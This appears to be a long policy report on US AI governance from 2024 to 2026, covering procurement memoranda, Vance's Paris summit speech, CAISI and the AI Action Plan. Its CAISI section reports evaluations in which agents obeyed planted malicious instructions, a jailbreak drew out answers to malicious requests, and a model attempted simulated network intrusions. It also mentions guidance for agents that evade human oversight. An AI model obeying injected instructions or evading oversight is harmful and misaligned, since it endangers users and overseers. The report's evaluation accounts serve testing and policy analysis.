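Young's rules for risky AI took effect on 1 December 2024, but most of her terms for generative AI applied only to contracts advertised or extended on or after 23 March 2025. Vought withdrew the whole memorandum eleven days after that date.

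*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the replacement memo M-25-22, drops the earlier terms on incident reports, discrimination tests, red-teaming documents and marking AI-generated content. Contracts must still secure the safeguards for high-impact AI and let agencies test products regularly. Agencies should also prevent vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. Brookings describes that restriction as new, though Young had already recommended it.

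Vought added a policy of buying American AI wherever the law allows. He rescinded the old contract terms immediately, but the new ones applied only after 180 days. Going by the wording of the two memoranda, neither covered a contract that an agency advertised and signed in the summer of 2025.

Accounts of the memoranda differed on how much had changed. The White House fact sheet reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet* said the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from Biden's. Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, and FedScoop reported that Chief AI Officers, their council and a special process for risky uses had all survived. The Federation of American Scientists described the new approach as a "more flexible, agency-driven model" with similar elements.

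Brookings is right about the offices and procedures. At least 57 agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers by July 2024, and Vought kept the position. The White House description is more accurate for the purchase of general-purpose models, because Vought removed most of the terms that dealt specifically with those models' dangers.

### Whether Biden's order had imposed "onerous" control

When Trump signed his January 2025 order, the White House said that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development. In December 2025 Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry", according to the Federal Register.

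Officials had required very little of frontier developers. Some had answered one compulsory survey, which was a burden, but officials had not taken control of development.

Companies that sold AI to the government faced more demands, but Young wrote that her purchasing memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". Vendors took on the new duties only by signing contracts that included them. Brookings argues that such terms can still affect private customers, because vendors rarely keep separate standards for government and business. Their effect would have grown with time, but most of the terms for generative AI had barely come into force.

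The complaint has more basis for federal agencies, which had to put up to fifteen safeguards in place for a single system. An agency with dozens of risky systems had a lot of paperwork. But these rules covered the government's own conduct, so they do not support a claim about control over the industry.

The White House's claim is more defensible if it is about expected regulation. Companies plan data centres and models years in advance, so the prospect of regulation can affect their decisions before any rule takes effect. Biden had asked for advice on overseeing dangerous models, and Commerce was preparing to collect regular reports, so investors could reasonably have expected more regulation if Biden's party had kept the White House. That is a reason to oppose the policy's direction, but it does not show that the order had already imposed onerous control.

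The Biden policy that came closest to such control, the licence to export model weights, rested on a different law.

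## Vance's speech at the Paris summit and the change in US diplomacy

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain had started at Bletchley Park in 2023. Vance began his speech, which lasted about 15 minutes, by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

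### The four priorities

Vance's first priority was to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and make the United States the partner that other countries choose. He argued that America had every part of the industry, from chip design to finished applications, and would probably attract over half of the roughly $700 billion that he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. Without naming China, he warned against partnering with authoritarian governments instead. He said they had exported cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and that countries that bought them had let a foreign power into their information networks.

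Vance's second point was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". As evidence, he cited two European Union laws. He said the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. These examples support a claim about privacy and content rules, but neither law deals with the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, which does. He added that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

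Vance's third priority was AI free from ideological bias. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American First World War soldiers as women, and he promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech. This fits awkwardly with his second point, because someone in government would have to decide what counts as bias.

Finally, he promised a "pro-worker growth path". He predicted that AI would make people more productive and never replace them, arguing that its most immediate uses in law, medicine and manufacturing almost all supplement human work. He offered no data for this and criticised AI industry leaders who expected otherwise. As part of this path, he proposed training, AI lessons in schools and "a seat at the table" for workers in major federal decisions.

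### Incumbents and the safety concerns that remained

Vance said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised to keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". This was Andreessen and Horowitz's argument, including their phrase "little tech". Altman's 2023 request for licensing fits Vance's description of an incumbent seeking safety rules.

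Asking who benefits from a rule is useful, but the answer cannot settle whether the rule is needed. Drug approval, for example, protects patients and also favours large companies that can afford the trials. Companies that ask for less regulation have an interest in the outcome too.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He warned against holding back on AI. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he added, "but focus matters".

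Vance did not list the concerns he wanted to keep, but he had earlier mentioned protecting children online, stopping authoritarian regimes from stealing American technology, and closing "pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous, and saw the danger mainly in hostile governments. He did not discuss accidents, models that escape human control, or an amateur using an American chatbot to make a weapon.

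That view supports export controls but gives little reason to require American developers to get permission before a release. It still allows the government to examine American models on national security grounds, which Trump's June 2026 order invited companies to permit. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vance wanted growth policies prioritised over safety. That is a fair account of his emphasis but omits the qualification.

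### The American position at Bletchley and Seoul

Biden's officials had signed the main statements at both earlier summits.

| Summit | Did the US sign? | What signatories agreed about frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Identify shared risks and build national policies based on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | Try to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
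| Paris, February 2025 | No | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | No concrete commitments |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They committed to "risk-based policies" suited to their own laws, including tools for safety testing. The declaration also endorses a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and does not mention licences.

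In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered the day before she joined that summit, Harris (2023) rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She argued that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of public safety. Vance also distrusted large technology companies, but he worried that they would write the regulations themselves.

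The AI Seoul Summit produced the more specific plan. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative set out to define when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

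In parallel, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the same date. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies would set risk thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, summed up the American position at the time as "Safety fosters innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

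Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework did not set a level of danger at which a regulator could refuse a licence. Agreed thresholds would have supplied one, but the ministers did not propose a regulator, and the thresholds might have remained advice to companies. Biden's diplomats were working on a technical foundation that licensing would need, but they were not asking anyone to adopt licensing.

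### The Paris declaration

France had moved the summits away from safety before Vance arrived. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS concluded that Vance clearly agreed with Macron's decision to talk less about risks and rights.

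The summit's declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) deals mainly with access to AI in poorer countries, competition, jobs and energy use. Signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on employment. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the declaration does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by the Paris summit.

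The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives a total of 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, perhaps because some governments signed late.

The United States refused to sign the summit declaration and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to give its reasons. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That is plausible, since Trump had revoked many of Biden's orders on diversity and climate three weeks earlier. A source close to the organisers told reporters that the refusal was expected because of American resistance to strict regulation, PYMNTS reported. This is a weaker explanation, because the declaration imposed no regulation.

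Britain also refused to sign the declaration, but it gave reasons. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little about the "harder questions around national security". A minister's letter written five months later, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (Twycross, 2025), repeated this explanation and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

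Britain officially objected that the declaration did too little on security, while the United States reportedly objected that it dealt too much with other subjects. The British prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with in the declaration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

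The US refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence about its frontier AI policy, because the text contained so little on dangerous models that a government strongly in favour of licensing could also have rejected it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

### A reset or an abandonment

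Supporters of the speech welcomed its shift away from safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary European regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should be free to release new technology without first getting permission. Licensing contradicts this principle because it requires such permission. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits devoted to safety.

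Critics thought governments were dropping risk policy just as it was becoming more necessary. CSIS reported that many civil society groups were extremely disappointed that leaders now talked about accelerating progress, even though frontier models had become far more capable since the Bletchley summit. A week before the Paris summit, more than a hundred contributors led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report, but participants discussed the risks it covered mostly at side events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

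Most of these complaints concerned the summit as a whole, and France shares responsibility for its agenda. The strongest criticism of Vance is that he told governments to focus on opportunity without proposing any way to identify a dangerous model. His supporters could answer that the Seoul process had missed its deadline for setting thresholds, but that is a reason to finish the work or find a better method, and Vance did not suggest doing either.

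### What followed from the speech

Vance's speech could change foreign governments' expectations and the position American diplomats took in later talks, but a vice president's speech has no legal force. Domestically, the January orders already required officials to review Biden's AI policies. Vance also did not need to withdraw the United States from the Bletchley and Seoul statements, because neither was binding and American officials could stop working on them.

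The United States kept to this position at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He also told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He turned Vance's first priority into a sales offer by urging countries to build their own AI on American technology instead.

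Yet the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, along with about 90 other countries and organisations, including China. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found this noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. It also reported that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. He objected mainly to international bodies making the rules.

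Signing the declaration required very little of the United States. The text called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The administration also had a reason to please India, the summit's host. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and other technology, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

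By the summer of 2026 the administration was putting more effort into Pax Silica, its own alliance, than into the United Nations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pax Silica summit in Washington that June, where 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". When the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July, the White House sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

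The fate of the international network of AI safety institutes is less clear. Raimondo had announced it at Seoul, and the United States hosted its first meeting in November 2024, where she told members, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", according to TIME. Trump's officials later renamed the American institute. BABL AI's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit*, an updated news story from an AI auditing company, describes a shift in the international work from policy statements to technical evaluation and measurement. If that is right, scientific cooperation outlasted the diplomacy around it, but the story gives no details of the American role.

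Europe had already begun to reconsider its approach to AI regulation when Vance spoke. Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", but Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported on the day of Vance's speech that Europe seemed to be having second thoughts about its strict approach. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect that August, according to Tanner and colleagues. The postponed obligations cover uses such as hiring and education. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European leaders had their own worries about falling behind. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including American companies selling in Europe, began to apply in August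 2025, six months after Vance's speech.

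## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The AI Safety Institute outlasted most of what Biden's officials had built for frontier AI. Trump's Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, but its scientists kept testing models that companies had agreed to share. The institute had never had the power to force companies to do anything. This probably helped it survive, because an administration opposed to regulation had no institute rules to repeal.

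### Testing by agreement before 2025

The Commerce Department set up the institute in late 2023 inside NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate AI developers. A company could therefore let the institute's scientists examine an unfinished model without handing evidence to a regulator. Elizabeth Kelly, previously an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became the first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, became head of AI safety.

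OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, and that other frontier companies had not signed.

For example, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They tested its abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available security puzzles, including three cryptography puzzles that none of the earlier models had solved. The best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes published these results on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and the agreement did not require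 OpenAI to wait for them.

### Departures and new wording in early 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and the administration did not include the institute in the summit. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was only a year old, so its staff, largely recent hires, had particular reason to worry. NIST dismissed far fewer people that spring, and it is unclear how many of the institute's staff left.

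In March WIRED reported that NIST had changed the agreement for members of the institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that helped it with research. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and now asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", a phrase from Trump's January order. These changes did not apply to the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models. NIST later removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

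Britain made a similar change without a change of government. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the week of the Paris summit and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

### The statement of 3 June 2025

Trump's officials seem to have dropped "safety" from the US institute's name at the last minute. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included the word, along with a draft announcement that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said two days earlier that people would want to know "Is this a safe model?" and that the government would offer a service to help, without regulating.

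On 3 June Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an inaccurate description of the institute, which had never issued a standard that a company had to follow.

The list of duties below Lutnick's statement shows what changed more clearly than the statement itself. The table compares these new duties, from the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), with the institute's duties under Commerce's 2024 strategy and Biden's October 2024 security memorandum.

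| Subject | AI Safety Institute | Renamed centre | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dealing with companies | Main government contact for AI developers | Industry's "primary point of contact" | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Dangers to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting maliciously on their own | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Autonomous behaviour no longer named |
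| Individual rights | Part of its mission | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Guidance | Guidelines on AI safety | Guidelines on AI security, and help with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Adversaries' models | No specific task | Test their abilities, look for back doors and foreign influence, and track who uses them | Added |
| Work abroad | Build a network of institutes that share testing methods | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and seek American dominance of AI standards | Added, in place of the network |

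The rows marked "kept" cover most of the institute's everyday work. Lutnick's staff even kept Biden's division of labour, in which the institute led unclassified testing and worked with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the institute's primary role "more or less the same". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which Chris MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had backed the Romney bill, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

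In the row on dangers, "demonstrable" could exclude any risk that scientists expect but cannot yet show in a test, which in 2025 arguably included a model escaping human control. The new duties mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Read strictly, they required the centre to look for hidden behaviour in Chinese models but not in American ones. The words "such as" allowed the centre to test for more, and it later did.

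The international network also survived. NIST's list of news from the centre includes a set of testing practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network, like its American member, had dropped "safety" from its name.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

The centre published its first big study of Chinese AI on 30 September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such studies. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

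- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
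- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick announced the study as proof that "American AI dominates". The hijacking result is the most useful for businesses because it concerns harm to companies that use the model honestly. The jailbreak result matters less than it appears to, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The centre pointed out this limitation in a later study.

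By its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, the centre was doing more sophisticated work. It wanted to know how far Chinese models were behind, which is difficult when each test has a different level of difficulty. It borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

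p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre fitted the ability and difficulty values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted them to a points scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

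The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own tests had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, including some private ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a well-known mathematics contest.

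NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 the centre had stressed that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money, and it gave the 2026 result just as much prominence. This is good evidence that its scientists were still reporting what they found.

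The reported gap then narrowed. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 and matched one from February 2026 in hacking.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The centre and the British institute worked together again in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two bodies published their findings on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

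In one of two hacking tests, Kimi K3 tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached that stage in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated 32-step break-in at a company with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

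The simulated company had no security staff, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

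Neither institute had any power over Moonshot. They could warn network owners a few days before the weights came out, and that was all.

### Work with American companies

The centre also kept testing American products, though it published much less about them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining these flaws with another kind of attack, the staff could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

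On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought in most of the frontier developers that had been missing in 2024. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified work in Lutnick's list.

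Some projects continued through both renamings. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with the data company Scale AI. The first, published in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI tried the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as risky. Its researchers did not find the pattern testers would expect, in which models refuse more often as the risk rises and the benefit falls.

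In autumn 2026 the centre returned to the subject that Lutnick's list had left out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents evade human oversight without being told to, including notifying the government. It covers AI systems in training and testing generally, not only foreign ones. In November the centre also published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft advice on measuring how much a model helps someone do harm, which, like the *Key Practices*, the Safety Institute could have published.

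### Money, leadership and the dispute over publishing

The centre had very little money for this work. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2026, the same as the institute received in 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the British budget at eight times the centre's. The two estimates largely agree once the loan is included, since both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

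Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on their leading models of mid-2026 credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses but did not credit the American centre with any. American testers may have reported some weaknesses privately.

In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the centre into law, with $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish. Until Congress passes one, a commerce secretary can rename it or change its duties by announcement.

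The centre had more trouble with its leadership than with its funding in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the director of NIST took over as acting head. In October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might then alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

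The centre's influence was limited in 2026. Trump's June order gave security agencies the lead in reviewing new models. Transformer found that the centre played only a peripheral part in deciding whether Anthropic and OpenAI could release their new models.

The administration also reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre keep publishing them, partly because they steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, since the centre published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 findings in July, and NIST's list has an item on another Chinese model released in August.

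The evidence better supports a narrower complaint from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who wrote to Lutnick that the centre no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 include no such results, although the 2025 study of DeepSeek had highlighted them.

### A new name or a new purpose

There is a strong case that only the name changed as far as testing is concerned. The centre stayed inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and added more, and continued to test whether AI models could help with hacking and weapons. It still worked with the British institute, and Christiano was still there in July 2026. When Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" that September, Commerce renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards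 for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The argument that the purpose changed rests on what the centre chose to publish. In late 2024 the institute published tests of new American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so that people could learn what those models could do. After the renaming, it mainly published evaluations of Chinese models, using American models for comparison. Most of its 40 or more evaluations have no public report. The government may know as much about American models as it did under Biden, or more, but it tells the public less. The centre also dropped fairness and individual rights, though these had been a small part of the institute's technical work.

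The second reading therefore fits the centre's public role, while the first fits its laboratory work. The upheavals of 2026 are weak evidence for either reading, because they began ten months after the renaming and had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic and its alarm about hacking than with Lutnick's list of duties.

After the renaming, the government still had a team able to test frontier models, which critics of licensing had said it lacked. A draft bill in Congress by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could release a model against the auditor's recommendations.

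## The AI Action Plan and federal pressure on state laws

On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which Trump had ordered in January. The plan covers innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power lines, and diplomacy and security. It assigns most tasks to a named agency but lists them as "Recommended Policy Actions". The plan is a policy document, not an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out. An agency therefore needs separate legal authority, usually from a statute, to carry out a recommendation.

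The plan proposes no licence for frontier models, and one passage comes close to ruling licences out. The chapter on open-weight models, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves the decision to release a model, open or closed, "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan describes Biden's AI order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is more accurate than the White House's complaint in January that the order had already imposed onerous control.

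Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day. One was meant to speed up permits for data centres, another created a programme to promote exports of American AI, and a third barred agencies from buying language models with an ideological slant. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found that by late August 2026 the export programme had received 78 applications but had not publicly chosen any. Several data-centre projects had entered the faster permit process, but there was no evidence yet that it had shortened the wait.

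### Six ways to remove or discourage rules

The plan gives federal officials six main ways to reduce regulation of AI or change what it covers.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can reach | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public request for rules to remove | White House science office | Nothing directly; it collects suggestions | Request published in September 2025 |
| Review of agency rules | The budget office (OMB), with each agency | Federal regulations, guidance and agreements | No repealed rule named in the Wilson Center's audit |
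| Review of past cases | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations begun under Biden, and all final orders | One settlement set aside in December 2025 |
| Edits to the AI risk framework | NIST | Voluntary advice to companies | Still in progress in August 2026 |
| Ban on ideological bias | OMB and agencies that buy AI | Language models sold to the government | Purchasing instructions issued in December 2025 |
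| Limits on funding | OMB and agencies that award grants | States that want federal money | Extended to broadband grants in December 2025 |

The science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules were hindering AI, including rules written on the assumption that a person does the work. OMB was then meant to use its review to press agencies to change those rules. But OMB cannot repeal another agency's regulation, and neither office can change a statute.

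The federal government had almost no rules on frontier developers to repeal. BIS had never finished its reporting rule, and Trump's officials had already declined to enforce the export licence for model weights. The remaining rules were general ones on subjects such as medicine and finance, which affect how people use AI. If OMB had removed all of them, the conditions for training and releasing a frontier model would have changed little.

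The FTC review had a clearer result. The FTC enforces Section 5, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and often settles cases through consent orders that limit what a company may do. In 2024 it used one to stop Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service likely to help users write false product reviews. On 22 December 2025 the commission set the order aside, its first action under the plan according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

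The FTC reversed the Rytr order because it found that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation in a way the plan forbade. In the second finding, the FTC treated the plan's recommendations as binding, but the first could have justified the decision alone. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024, so he might well have reversed the order without the plan.

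The FTC's reasoning also conflicts with the usual case for licensing. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the commission objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". A licence for frontier models would restrict a product for that reason. But the commission was interpreting existing consumer law, and Congress could still write a law based on what a model might be used for.

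Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework that companies use to organise their own checks on AI. For example, NIST would have to change a passage that recommends diversity in the teams that manage AI risks. More than a year after the plan came out, NIST's web page for the framework still listed the revision as in progress.

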